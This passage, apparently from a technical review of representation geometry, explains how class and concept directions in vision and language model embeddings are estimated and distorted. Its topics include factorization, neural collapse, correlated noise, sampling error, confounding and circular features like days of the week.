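A cutoff on the first axis separates cats from dogs in every row except the third, where both scores are low. In the last row factorization is 0, but the cutoff still works because the background has so little effect. A network can also score high on both, and Lindsey and Issa told their reviewers that they do not consider the two strategies mutually exclusive.

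Factorization can depend heavily on the 90% threshold. Suppose the other parameters put 91% of their variance on one axis and 9% on a second, and all the background variance lies on the second. The first axis alone passes the threshold, so factorization is 1. If the split were 89% and 11%, the subspace would need both axes and factorization would drop to 0.

Lindsey and Issa therefore also use a version without a threshold. If A is the covariance matrix of the variation due to the parameter and B is the matrix for the other parameters, the score is

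1 − tr(AB) / √(tr(A²) tr(B²)),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In the example with two axes, this score moves only from 0.90 to 0.88. When each parameter has a single axis, both versions equal 1 − cos² of the angle between the axes. Lindsey and Issa's main results held for both versions and for other thresholds. Since both depend on right angles, stretching the coordinates can change them.

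### Separate dimensions without a constant direction

The factorization score does not measure how embeddings are arranged inside a subspace. Lindsey and Issa list this as a limitation, and it matters for class directions. In the following example, changing the background moves cat embeddings along the second axis and dog embeddings along the third.

| | Indoors | Outdoors | Class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
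| Cat | (0, −1.5, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Dog | (2, 0, −1.5) | (2, 0, 1.5) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Dog minus cat | (2, 1.5, −1.5) | (2, −1.5, 1.5) | (2, 0, 0) |

Factorization of the background is 1, because the background never moves an embedding along the first axis. But the indoor and outdoor class differences have a cosine of −0.06. If each group is a tight cloud, a classifier trained on the indoor embeddings mislabels every outdoor cat and dog. The pooled mean difference, (2, 0, 0), separates cats from dogs perfectly in both settings.

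Lindsey and Issa expect a fully factorized representation to be highly "abstract", Bernardi and colleagues' term for representations with good cross-condition generalization. The example is an exception, so a high factorization score can't replace a parallelism score. High factorization does show that the background doesn't distort the average class direction, if the analyst computes that direction from a balanced mix of contexts.

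### Rotating the class means in recorded brain activity

Lindsey and Issa first applied the scores to existing recordings from two areas of the macaque visual system, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which receives input from V4. Each area had 128 recording sites, and the monkeys saw 64 objects in varying poses on varying backgrounds. Both scores were higher in IT than in V4. Random directions are close to perpendicular in high dimensions, so some factorization could arise by chance, but factorization in both areas was higher than in a control with shuffled object labels.

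To test whether factorization helps a classifier, they altered the recorded data. They split each response into the mean for its object and the deviation from that mean. They then rotated the set of object means so that the means varied most in the direction where the deviations varied most, second most in the direction where the deviations varied second most, and so on. Finally, they added the original deviations back.

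In the original cat and dog example, this rotation turns dog minus cat from (2, 0, 0) into (0, 2, 0). The difference now lies along the axis on which changing the background moves every embedding by 3 units. Relative to the average cat, the cats are at −1.5 and 1.5 on that axis and the dogs are at 0.5 and 3.5, so no cutoff separates them. The rotation does not change the distance between the means or the spread within each class.

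The rotation left invariance unchanged in both brain areas, but it lowered factorization and sharply reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying the object. The original accuracy therefore depended on the direction of the variation within each class as well as its amount. But the rotation is an extreme case, because it lines up the strongest class directions with the strongest sources of interference. It does not show how much a moderate loss of factorization would reduce accuracy, or whether the monkey's own brain reads out objects as the linear classifier does.

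### What training does to vision models

With computer models, Lindsey and Issa could run a larger test. They took 100 base scenes and made 10 versions of each scene for each of four parameters: background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. They ran the resulting 4,000 images through a range of networks, some trained with object labels and others without.

Trained networks had higher factorization than an untrained ResNet-50 for all four parameters. Their invariance was typically higher for background and lighting but lower for pose and viewpoint. Training therefore seems to make networks more sensitive to an object's pose while keeping the effect of pose in dimensions more separate from other information. The comparison used only one untrained architecture, although most of the trained models shared it.

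The team then compared each network with 12 datasets of neural recordings, brain scans and behaviour from macaques and humans. For every parameter, networks with higher factorization tended to predict these data better. Networks with higher invariance to background and lighting also tended to predict the data better, but those with higher invariance to pose or viewpoint did not. Factorization and object classification accuracy together were a better predictor of which networks would match the brain than accuracy alone.

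A reviewer objected that the usual way of predicting neural responses fits an arbitrary linear map from the model to the brain. Such a map need not preserve right angles, so a good fit is little evidence about right angles in the brain. Lindsey and Issa added a comparison based on which pairs of images evoke similar responses, and factorization was again associated with a better match. The evidence from models remains correlational, because the networks also differed in many other ways.

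In *Contrastive-Equivariant Self-Supervised Learning Improves Alignment with Primate Visual Area IT*, Yerxa, Feather and colleagues (2024) changed the training instead. Standard training without labels takes two altered versions of a photograph, such as different crops, and rewards the network for giving them similar outputs. Yerxa and colleagues added a second objective. They applied the same two alterations to different photographs, subtracted one version's output from the other's for each photograph, and rewarded the network when the difference vectors were similar. This in effect trains the network to make the differences parallel, though the objective applies to the outputs of a small extra network attached to the embeddings.

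The change made the effects of the alterations more similar across photographs. It also generally increased the factorization of these effects from image content, although the objective did not directly reward this. For each of three training methods and four IT datasets, at least one network with the second objective predicted the recordings better than the network without it. The experiment supports a causal role for the training objective, but it cannot separate the effects of parallelism and factorization because it changed both together.

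Keeping the extra information did not always help with other tasks. Networks that kept it did better in 15 of 18 tests on new classification datasets when they were trained on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They did worse in most of the tests when trained on the full 1,000 classes.

### Neural collapse as the extreme of discarding

If training makes embeddings fully invariant to differences within a class, they all equal the class mean, as nearly happened in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. This contraction is the first part of neural collapse. The class means also become equally distant from the overall mean and from each other. The weights for each class converge to the direction from the overall mean to the class mean, so encoding and readout directions coincide. The network then effectively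 assigns each input to the nearest class mean.

Equal spacing fixes the angles between class differences. Let a, b and c be three class means measured from the overall mean, each of length r, in a network with C classes. The dot product of any two of them is −r²/(C − 1). Then

(a − c) · (b − c) = a·b − a·c − c·b + c·c = r²C/(C − 1),

|a − c|² = |b − c|² = 2r²C/(C − 1).

The cosine between the two differences is the first quantity divided by the second, which is 0.5 for any number of classes. The three means form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the differences is 60 degrees.

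The result holds whatever the classes mean. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that a collapsed network places cars as far from trucks as from dogs. The differences "car minus dog" and "truck minus dog" then have a cosine of 0.5, and so do "car minus truck" and "dog minus truck". Each difference separates its two classes perfectly, but the angles between the differences don't show which classes are alike.

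Under full collapse, two differences that share no class are perpendicular, because all four dot products in (a − b) · (c − d) are equal and cancel. If a network learns only the labels "cat" and "dog", full collapse erases the background, so dog minus cat is the same indoors and outdoors and the parallelism score is 1. If it learns four separate labels, "indoor cat", "outdoor cat", "indoor dog" and "outdoor dog", the indoor difference is perpendicular to the outdoor one and the score is 0.

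Zhao and colleagues observed small transformers approaching this state as they trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input combined one of two colours with one of four shapes, and each of the eight combinations had its own label. Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar embeddings, although nothing in the labels connected them. In models with enough capacity, this structure faded with further training and the embeddings moved towards equal spacing. A class direction from an early checkpoint may therefore contain more information about how concepts are related than one from the end of training.

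### How complete the collapse is

The original study trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets, and later work shows that collapse depends on how a model is trained. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found no strong evidence of collapse within the usual training time for ResNet-50 on two image datasets or for BERT, a language model, on two text datasets. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) reports that the training algorithm also affects whether collapse occurs. Researchers also disagree about whether collapse extends from training images to new ones.

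A network that has collapsed by the standard measures may still keep information it seems to have discarded. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs such as "airplane or dog". They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until the embeddings formed five tight, evenly spaced clusters. Inside each cluster, the two original classes still formed separate groups. The team recovered these groups with a clustering method that didn't use the original labels, then trained a linear classifier on them. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the ten original classes in new images, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels.

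A parameter with an invariance score close to 1 therefore has a small effect relative to the rest, but a classifier may still be able to recover it. This means collapse is not a reliable way to remove private information from embeddings.

Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, found another kind of remaining structure. In their fully connected networks, a standard ratio of within-class to between-class variance fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10. Yet when they split a class's images in half, the patterns of correlation between neurons differed more between the halves than they had before training. The two results are compatible because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the variation. Part of the increase came from neurons that had become inactive for whole classes, but it persisted when they excluded most of these neurons.

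### Why language models keep their variation

Language models seem unlikely to show collapse. The conditions for collapse listed in *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) include that very similar embeddings belong to the same class and that training continues past zero error. Language modeling often meets neither condition, since the same few words can have many reasonable continuations. Zhao and colleagues counter that long contexts almost never repeat, so each one in effect has a single correct next token, and theory would then predict collapse.

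In *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, Abrahao (2026) measured how embeddings vary in 14 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. He treated each next token as a class and grouped the tokens into ten categories by the similarity of their mean embeddings. In 13 of the models, 79–91% of the variance was between embeddings with the same next token, whereas full collapse would leave none. Differences between categories accounted for only 4–12%. The exception, GPT-2 XL, still had 69% of its variance between embeddings with the same next token. Larger models were not consistently closer to collapse.

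Abrahao also withdrew some of his earlier evidence for equal spacing, which was that the means of K categories had an average cosine near −1/(K − 1), the value that collapse predicts. Means measured from their overall average always add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their average cosine must be exactly −1/(K − 1), whether or not they are equally spaced. For example, each corner of a square has cosines of 0, 0 and −1 with the other three, which average to −1/3, just as for four fully collapsed classes. Yet opposite sides of the square are parallel, while the corresponding differences between collapsed classes are perpendicular. A test for equal spacing therefore has to measure how much the individual cosines vary.

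Abrahao argues that the variation persists because the model can't predict well without it. If the right word within a category depends on the context, the embeddings used to predict that category can't all be identical, or the model would give the same probabilities every time. He proves a minimum spread for the binary case and conjectures that one exists in general. Consistent with this argument, the mean embeddings of individual tokens were more spread out in categories where context gave more information about which token came next. The total variance showed no such relationship, so the theory does not explain why the share is as large as 79–91%.

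During training, the share of variance between categories in the Pythia models peaked at 15–21%, fell to 5–7%, and then partly recovered in four of the six model sizes. The early rise and fall resemble the pattern in Zhao and colleagues' artificial languages, but the recovery does not. These shares measure how much variation a model keeps, but not whether that variation lies at right angles to the differences between categories.

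## How variation off the class axis distorts a direction

Embeddings of the same class vary in many directions besides the class difference. This *off-axis variance* can distort an estimated direction in three ways. It tilts a classifier's weights when it is correlated with variation along the class difference. It moves the estimated class means away from their true positions when samples are small. And part of it ends up in the mean difference when the classes come from different mixes of contexts. Collecting more examples fixes only the second problem, which is sampling error.

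### Correlated noise tilts a classifier

Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the average dog differs from the average cat by (2, 0). Within each class, the embeddings follow a normal distribution with covariance

Σ = [[1, 1.8], [1.8, 4]].

The second number has the same average for cats and dogs, but within each class it has a correlation of 0.9 with the first.

A classifier whose weights are the mean difference depends only on the first number. Its cutoff lies 1 unit from each class mean, and the standard deviation is also 1, so the classifier is right 84% of the time.

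The second number can improve on this. A cat with an unusually high first number could pass for a dog, but it usually has a high second number too, which gives it away. With weights (1, b), the class means are still 2 units apart whatever b is, and the variance of the score within each class is

1 + 3.6b + 4b².

This is smallest at b = −0.45, where it equals 0.19. The cutoff is then 2.3 standard deviations from each class mean, and accuracy rises to 99%. The weights (1, −0.45) are 24 degrees from the mean difference.

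They are an example of *Fisher's linear discriminant*, which Ronald Fisher proposed in 1936. If δ is the mean difference, it chooses the weights w that maximise

(wᵀδ)² / (wᵀΣw),

the squared gap between the class means divided by the variance within the classes. Setting the gradient to zero shows that Σw must be a multiple of δ, so

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ.

Here the discriminant direction Σ⁻¹δ is (10.5, −4.7), a multiple of (1, −0.45). If the two classes are equally common and have normal distributions with the same covariance, no classifier makes fewer errors than this discriminant. The discriminant points along the mean difference only when variation in that direction is uncorrelated with variation at right angles to it. The earlier cat and dog example met this condition because the background moved embeddings at right angles to the mean difference.

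### Turning a readout into a pattern

Neuroscientists encountered this problem when they fitted classifiers to brain recordings and read the weights as a map of where the brain processes something. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns that a surgeon who relied on such a map could cut in the wrong place. In one of the paper's examples, only the first of two measurement channels differs between the conditions, yet the best classifier gives the second channel twice as much weight.

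They derive a formula that converts readout directions (filters) into encoding directions (patterns):

A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹.

The columns of W are the readout directions, Σₓ is the covariance of all the data with the classes pooled, and Σₛ is the covariance of the readout scores. For a single concept, the pattern is Σₓw divided by the variance of the score. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the same estimate for image patches.

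In the example, the gap between the classes adds 1 to the variance of the first number, so Σₓ is [[2, 1.8], [1.8, 4]]. With w = (1, −0.45), Σₓw is (1.19, 0) and the variance of the score is 1.19. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), the direction of the mean difference.

Haufe and colleagues show that for Fisher's discriminant, the pattern is always proportional to the covariance between the embedding and the class label. With two classes, this covariance is proportional to the mean difference, so an analyst who has the labels can subtract the class means instead of using the formula. The formula is more useful when a readout direction was found without labels, or when a new context has the same encoding direction but different noise. In the second case, solving the equation for W gives the best readout for the new context.

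The team tested the formula on simulated recordings from 64 channels. They planted a weak signal in two corners of the grid and a stronger distractor that overlapped with it in one corner. The weights of an ordinary logistic classifier correlated at only 0.44 with the true map of the signal. Penalties on large weights raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, but every version still put large weights in a corner that contained the distractor and no signal. When the team converted the weights into patterns, the patterns correlated at 0.96 to 0.99 with the true map.

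They also found support in a real recording of electrical activity on the scalp. Signals spread through the head in a known way, which limits what the scalp map of a single source can look like. For five components of the resting alpha rhythm, a single small source in the brain could reproduce the patterns almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The correlations for the filters were 0.27 to 0.56.

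The conversion's accuracy depends on the classifier's readout. If some noise remains in its score, the pattern will include the dimensions that carry that noise. Haufe and colleagues add that the conversion can't separate two processes that are correlated with each other.

### Concept tests in vision models

Concept testing in vision models usually relies on readout weights. In the earlier example of "striped" and "zebra", Kim and colleagues take the direction from a linear classifier and call its weights a *concept activation vector*. They measure how fast the class score changes along this vector h:

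sensitivity = ∇f · h,

where ∇f is the gradient of the class score. The TCAV score, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity. A score near 0.5 suggests that the concept has little influence.

A tilted vector can make this test give the wrong result. Suppose a network's score for some class depends only on the second number in the example above, so its gradient is (0, 1). Changing a cat into a dog doesn't change the second number, so the true sensitivity is 0. But with the readout weights (1, −0.45) as the direction, the measured sensitivity is −0.45 for every image and the TCAV score is 0. The analyst would conclude that looking like a dog always lowers the class score, when it has no effect.

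In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) propose using the pattern as the concept vector, obtained by regressing each dimension of the embedding on the concept label. They prove that for yes-or-no labels this gives the mean difference. They also prove that logistic regression and support vector machines, like Fisher's discriminant, tend to produce directions that tilt away from the concept direction when this reduces the score's variance.

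To compare the two kinds of vector, they used images in which they controlled the concept. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of children's hands, and generated cartoon birds with interchangeable parts. They embedded each image with and without the concept, and subtracted the second embedding from the first to get a true concept direction for that image. For each concept vector, they averaged its cosine with these directions.

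The mean difference was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine were, in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and on all three datasets. The support vector machine was better at separating images with and without the concept. Rescaling the embedding dimensions before fitting brought its weights closer to the true direction, but the mean difference was still closer.

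The birds also provided a test of TCAV. Each of the ten species had one defining part and the other parts were random, so a network could only recognise a species by its defining part. The TCAV score for that part should therefore be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, mean differences gave the largest possible distance from 0.5, which is also 0.5, and classifier weights gave a smaller one. In ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance. The distance is the same whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a vector that pointed backwards for every image would also have reached the maximum.

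Pahde and colleagues then used the vectors to repair networks that had learned to rely on a planted clue. They retrained each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the concept vector and tested it on images that all contained the clue. For VGG16 and the timestamps, accuracy was 0.28 before the repair, 0.37 with the best classifier weights and 0.69 with the mean difference. The mean difference had a smaller advantage with brightened X-rays, where the accuracies were 0.50, 0.70 and 0.75. In a vision transformer, the best classifier weights did about as well as the mean difference on both tasks.

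Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for detecting whether a concept is present. Their advice matches the arithmetic above, where the tilt raised accuracy from 84% to 99%.

### Too few examples

Even without correlated noise, a mean difference can be far from the true direction because each class mean is an estimate. Suppose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 2 7B, with a variance of 1 in each dimension and no correlations, and the true class means are 5 units apart. With n examples per class, the estimated difference has an error of variance 2/n in every dimension. The errors are tiny individually, but together they have an expected squared length of 8,192/n. In so many dimensions, the error is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, so by Pythagoras' theorem the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

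5 / √(25 + 8,192/n).

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true direction | Cosine between two independent estimates | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 66% |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 98% |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 99% |

With 100 examples per class, the estimated direction is about 61 degrees off but still classifies 89% of new embeddings correctly, so good accuracy doesn't show that a direction is right.

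Sampling error also lowers parallelism scores. If the class difference were estimated in two contexts, with 100 examples per class in each, the parallelism score would be about 0.23 even if the true differences were identical. Comparing estimates from two halves of one context's data shows how much of the disagreement comes from sampling.

More generally, the cosine with the true direction is about

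1 / √(1 + 2/(n · SNR)),

where SNR is the *signal-to-noise ratio*, the squared length of the true mean difference divided by the total within-class variance. In the example it is 25/4,096, or about 0.006. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 then takes about 1,400 examples per class.

Contrastive pairs reduce the number of examples needed, because variation shared by the two members of a pair cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the members of each pair share 90% of the within-class variance, the squared length of the error falls to a tenth. Then 100 pairs give a cosine of 0.87, the same as 1,000 unpaired examples per class.

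### A theory of learning from a few examples

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, work out how sampling error and the shape of the classes together determine accuracy. Their classifier is the nearest-mean rule, with each class mean estimated from m examples. For new examples of class a, the error rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

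SNRₐ = ½ · [S + (R_b²/Rₐ² − 1)/m] / √(1/(Dₐm) + O_b/m + Oₐ).

This SNR differs from the ratio above because it also depends on the number of examples and on the directions in which the classes vary. Rₐ² and R_b² are the total variances of the two classes, and the other quantities are as follows.

- S, the *signal*, is the squared distance between the true class means divided by Rₐ².
- The *bias*, R_b²/Rₐ² − 1, compares the sizes of the classes.
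- Dₐ, the *dimension*, is roughly the number of directions in which class a varies substantially. If λᵢ is the variance along each principal direction, Dₐ = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ².
- Oₐ and O_b, the *signal-noise overlaps*, measure how much each class varies along the line between the means.

The bias arises because an estimated mean from a widely spread class tends to be further from all examples, including new ones from that class. The classifier therefore assigns too many new examples of the more variable class to the compact one. With a single training image of each of two flowers, it recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. The bias shrinks as m, the number of training examples per class, grows.

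Accuracy also depends on how many dimensions the variance is spread over. In the 4,096-dimensional example with 100 examples per class, putting all the variance into 64 dimensions, with a variance of 64 in each, lowers accuracy from 89% to about 57%. The expected length of the error in the estimated direction stays the same, so the estimate's cosine with the true direction is still about 0.48. But the error now lies in the same dimensions in which new embeddings vary widely. When the variance is spread over thousands of dimensions, little of it lines up with the error.

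The formula above contains only the dominant terms. St-Yves and colleagues, who applied the theory to brain scans, add a term for the overlap between the directions in which the two classes vary. In the example with equal variance everywhere, this term is as large as the one for dimension, and getting the 89% in the table requires both.

As m grows, every noise term shrinks except Oₐ, which comes from variation in the new examples themselves. In the earlier example with covariance [[1, 1.8], [1.8, 4]], SNRₐ therefore approaches 1 and the accuracy approaches 84%. To exceed 84%, a classifier has to use the covariance as well as the means. Sorscher and colleagues found that a maximum-margin classifier, which can take the variation into account, did no better than class means with up to about eight images per class but did better with more. This limits how far the good results that Li and colleagues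 reported with class means generalize.

The predictions closely matched the measured error rates in ResNet-50 and in recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex. On pairs drawn from 1,000 image categories that ResNet-50 had not seen in training, its accuracy averaged 92.0% with one image per class and 98.6% with five. On a different set of pictures, with five images per class, accuracy was 84% for the brain recordings and 93% for ResNet-50. The classes had a dimension of about 35 in the network and 12 in the brain, both far smaller than the number of neurons.

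In one experiment, the team predicted the class means of new categories from the categories' names, using word embeddings and a single rotation, shift and rescaling fitted on familiar categories. The predicted means were further from the true means than a single image's embedding was. Classification using the predicted means was still slightly better, 93.4% against 92.0%, because the images varied less along the line between those means.

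*Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* presents a later theory of linear readouts that also separates errors that disappear with more samples from errors that remain. One term in the remaining error depends on how much the directions of different variables overlap.

### Confounding

Suppose that 80% of the dogs in the original example were outdoors but only 20% of the cats. The average dog is then (2, 2.4, 0), the average cat is (0, 0.6, 0), and the mean difference is (2, 1.8, 0), which is 42 degrees from the true direction. The extra 1.8 is the outdoors vector's length of 3 multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the fractions of dogs and cats that were outdoors. Adding more photographs with the same mix would not reduce this error.

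In this case, a classifier can be closer to the true direction than the mean difference is. If every embedding also has independent noise with a variance of 1 in each dimension, the weights of Fisher's discriminant are proportional to (2, 0.74, 0), which is only 20 degrees off. The discriminant gives the background less weight because it varies a lot within each class. Haufe and colleagues' formula would convert these weights back into (2, 1.8, 0), bringing back the whole error. The advantage that Pahde and colleagues found for mean differences therefore depends on how the images were collected. Their bird parts were random, so one part couldn't stand in for another, as features can in ordinary photographs.

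If the analyst knows whether each photograph was taken indoors or outdoors, they can correct the distortion. The raw difference between dogs and cats is (2, 1.8, 0), and the raw difference between outdoors and indoors is (1.2, 3, 0). Each equals its own true vector plus 0.6 times the other's true vector. Subtracting 0.6 times the raw outdoors difference from the raw dog difference leaves (1.28, 0, 0), and dividing that by 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 gives the true dog–cat vector, (2, 0, 0).

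### Joint regression on all concept labels

Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, do the same for 256 concepts at once. If Y is a table of concept labels for n images and Z is a table of their embeddings, both with their averages subtracted, the estimated concept vectors are the rows of

B = (YᵀY/n + αI)⁻¹ YᵀZ/n.

The factor YᵀZ/n contains the raw differences between images with and without each concept, scaled by how common the concept is. Multiplying by the inverse of the label covariance removes the part of each difference that comes from the other concepts. The *ridge penalty* α keeps the inverse stable when labels are rare or nearly always occur together, but leaves a little confounding. With their setting of 0.01, the dog direction in the example would be 3 degrees off instead of 42.

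The method needs a label for every concept on every image. Zhou and Gerych used Gemma 4, a multimodal language model, to generate visual properties such as "soft" and "decorative" for photographs of everyday objects. They merged synonyms, kept the 256 most common properties, and used the model to label every image for each property. They computed the embeddings with SigLIP 2 followed by an adapter, a small trainable network.

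The adapter was first trained only to match images with their captions. Mean differences for different concepts then had a root-mean-square cosine of 0.171 over all pairs. Joint regression on the same embeddings lowered this to 0.111, so about a third of the apparent overlap came from concepts that occur together.

Removing this confounding barely improved results on a practical test of adding concepts. The test adds up each image's scores on ten concept directions and checks whether the image with those ten properties ranks in the top five of 278. The success rate was 0.572 with mean differences and 0.575 with joint regression.

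Zhou and Gerych therefore also trained the adapter to make the regression vectors perpendicular. This lowered the typical cosine to 0.057 and raised the success rate to 0.728. Random directions in the adapter's 256 dimensions would have a typical cosine of about 0.063, so hardly any systematic overlap remained. Applying the same training to mean differences gave a cosine of 0.124 and a success rate of 0.620. But this training changes the embeddings, so the lower overlap in the retrained space doesn't show how SigLIP 2 itself represents the concepts.

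Mean differences were still better for detecting single concepts. They scored 0.907 with the caption-trained adapter, against 0.868 for the full method, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector can benefit from concepts that co-occur with its target. In the confounded example, knowing that a photograph was taken outdoors helps to guess that it shows a dog.

Joint regression can only adjust for labelled concepts. Zhou and Gerych acknowledge that an omitted concept can distort the result, that the language model may have mislabelled some images, and that the estimates are not true causal effects. Even with perfect labels, regression can't separate concepts that always occur together, like the dogs and collars in the earlier example.

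The regression also assumes that a concept adds the same vector in every context. In the earlier example, the class difference is (2, 0, 0) indoors and (2, 0, 2) outdoors, but ordinary joint regression on the confounded mix of photographs returns (2, 0, 1), which is wrong in both settings.

The choice of labels also changes what the estimate means. If "animal" is one of the labels, the vector for "dog" represents only how dogs differ from other animals, which may or may not be the concept the analyst had in mind.

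### Where mean differences lie in language models

Correlated noise does less harm when the class difference does not lie along the directions in which embeddings vary most. Acharya and colleagues provide indirect evidence from 17 language models. For each of 27 concepts, such as verb tense or gender, they averaged the differences between the final-layer embeddings of paired words. They then measured how much of each mean difference lay along each principal direction of the vocabulary's unembedding vectors, ordered from highest to lowest variance.

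The mean differences tended to lie in low-variance directions. Counting from the highest-variance direction down, the directions needed to capture half of a mean difference's squared length held 93% of the vocabulary's variance on average, compared with 76% for random vectors. The gap was clear in 14 of the models, close to zero in the two Llama 3.2 models, and reversed in OLMoE.

Acharya and colleagues also report a second score, which was negative in all 17 models, and they interpret it as avoidance of high-variance directions. The negative sign alone is weak evidence for this, because random vectors also have negative scores, between about −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models for which they give this baseline. Random vectors score negative because they spread their length evenly over all directions, and most directions have low variance.

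Subtraction alone could also produce the pattern, because paired words share many strong components that cancel. The team checked this with two methods that don't subtract one word from the other. One used features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break embeddings into a small number of active parts, and found scores of −0.19 to −0.28 in three models. The other used linear probes, and its results are less convincing because the probes in Qwen 2.5 3B scored −0.185, barely below the −0.175 of random vectors.

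These results concern the variance of the vocabulary, which can differ from the within-class covariance of the embeddings. Only the within-class covariance determines how far a classifier tilts, and Acharya and colleagues did not measure it.

They suggest that the high-variance directions mainly hold grammatical information. In six of eight models, classifiers identified a word's part of speech more accurately from the 10% of directions with the most variance than from the 10% with the least. The advantage was only 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points, and the two Qwen 2.5 models showed the reverse.

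Differences between the unembedding vectors of paired words did the opposite, favouring high-variance directions in all four models tested. We would expect such a contrast from the theory behind the causal inner product, because multiplying a readout direction by the inverse of the vocabulary's covariance shrinks its high-variance components.

Acharya and colleagues tested the causal inner product by transferring a concept vector from one language to another. They whitened the vector with the covariance of the first language's vocabulary, rotated it to fit the second language, and undid the whitening with the second language's covariance. The transfer works well if the resulting vector has a high cosine with the concept vector computed directly in the second language.

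A control experiment repeated the procedure with covariance matrices that had the same variances but randomly chosen axes. If the causal inner product captured something about meaning, the real axes should have done better. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, the real matrices beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time and the randomised ones 51.0% of the time, a difference well within chance (p = 0.95). The average gain in cosine over plain rotation was only about 0.001 in both cases. Any benefit therefore came from *spectral regularization*, which damps some directions relative to others regardless of what they mean.

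## Concepts that do not fit on one direction

Some concepts have no single correct vector, so a mean difference misleads even with unlimited data and perfectly balanced contexts. Small samples and confounding are a separate problem, because they distort the estimate of a direction that does exist.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that language models place the days of the week in order around a circle. In an idealised version with a circle of radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0) and each later day is about 51.4 degrees (360/7) further round.

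| Step | Difference vector | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Tuesday | (−0.38, 0.78) | 116° |
| Tuesday to Wednesday | (−0.85, 0.19) | 167° |
| Wednesday to Thursday | (−0.68, −0.54) | 219° |
| Thursday to Friday | (0, −0.87) | 270° |
| Friday to Saturday | (0.68, −0.54) | 321° |
| Saturday to Sunday | (0.85, 0.19) | 13° |
| Sunday to Monday | (0.38, 0.78) | 64° |

Every step from one day to the next has length 0.87, but its direction turns by 51.4 degrees each day and comes full circle in a week. As with the grid columns that Higgins and colleagues placed around a circle, the steps add up to zero, so averaging "tomorrow minus today" over the week gives no direction.

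Leaving out one pair gives a worse result. The six steps from Monday to Sunday add up to Sunday minus Monday, so their average is a sixth of the vector from Monday to the day *before* it. The average alone does not reveal the problem, but the parallelism score does. If we treat the starting day as the context, the average cosine over the 21 pairs formed from all seven steps is −0.17.

The difference between one day and the average of the other six works for some purposes. For Monday, this difference is (1.17, 0). Monday scores 1 along this direction and the next highest days, Tuesday and Sunday, score 0.62, so a cutoff can pick out Monday. But adding the vector to Thursday gives (0.27, 0.43), which is closest to Tuesday rather than Monday.

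Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. If latitude and longitude vary independently, they count as two one-dimensional features. A circle can't be split this way because each coordinate limits the other. To find irreducible features, the team grouped the vectors that a sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild GPT-2's embeddings, and scored 1,000 groups on how hard they were to split. The groups for days, months and years all ranked in the top 30. The team found few other interpretable groups and was not sure why.

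They also tested whether models use the circle. Mistral 7B correctly completed 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar prompts about months. They then moved the day's embedding to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of it with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's whole embedding. GPT-2 has the same kind of circle but got only 8 of the 49 prompts right, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

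The circle may come from the training text rather than from a need to calculate. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of many Wikipedia passages. Neighbouring months tend to appear together, and the months formed a circle when plotted on their top two principal components, before the team had trained any network. A small network trained to compress each record into 1,000 numbers also arranged the months in a circle.

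### Straight lines through curved regions

In the idealised week, adding half of the vector "Thursday minus Monday" to a Monday embedding gives a point 0.22 units from the centre of the circle, far from every day.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested what a model does with such embeddings. At layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, they averaged the embeddings of all questions with the same answer, such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and "What day is three days after Sunday?". They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and a second curve through the model's average output probabilities. Then they moved embeddings from one average to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along the first curve.

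Along the curve, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-consecutive days, and near the midpoint unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by Goodfire, the company behind the study, describes a straight path on which none of the predicted words were days.

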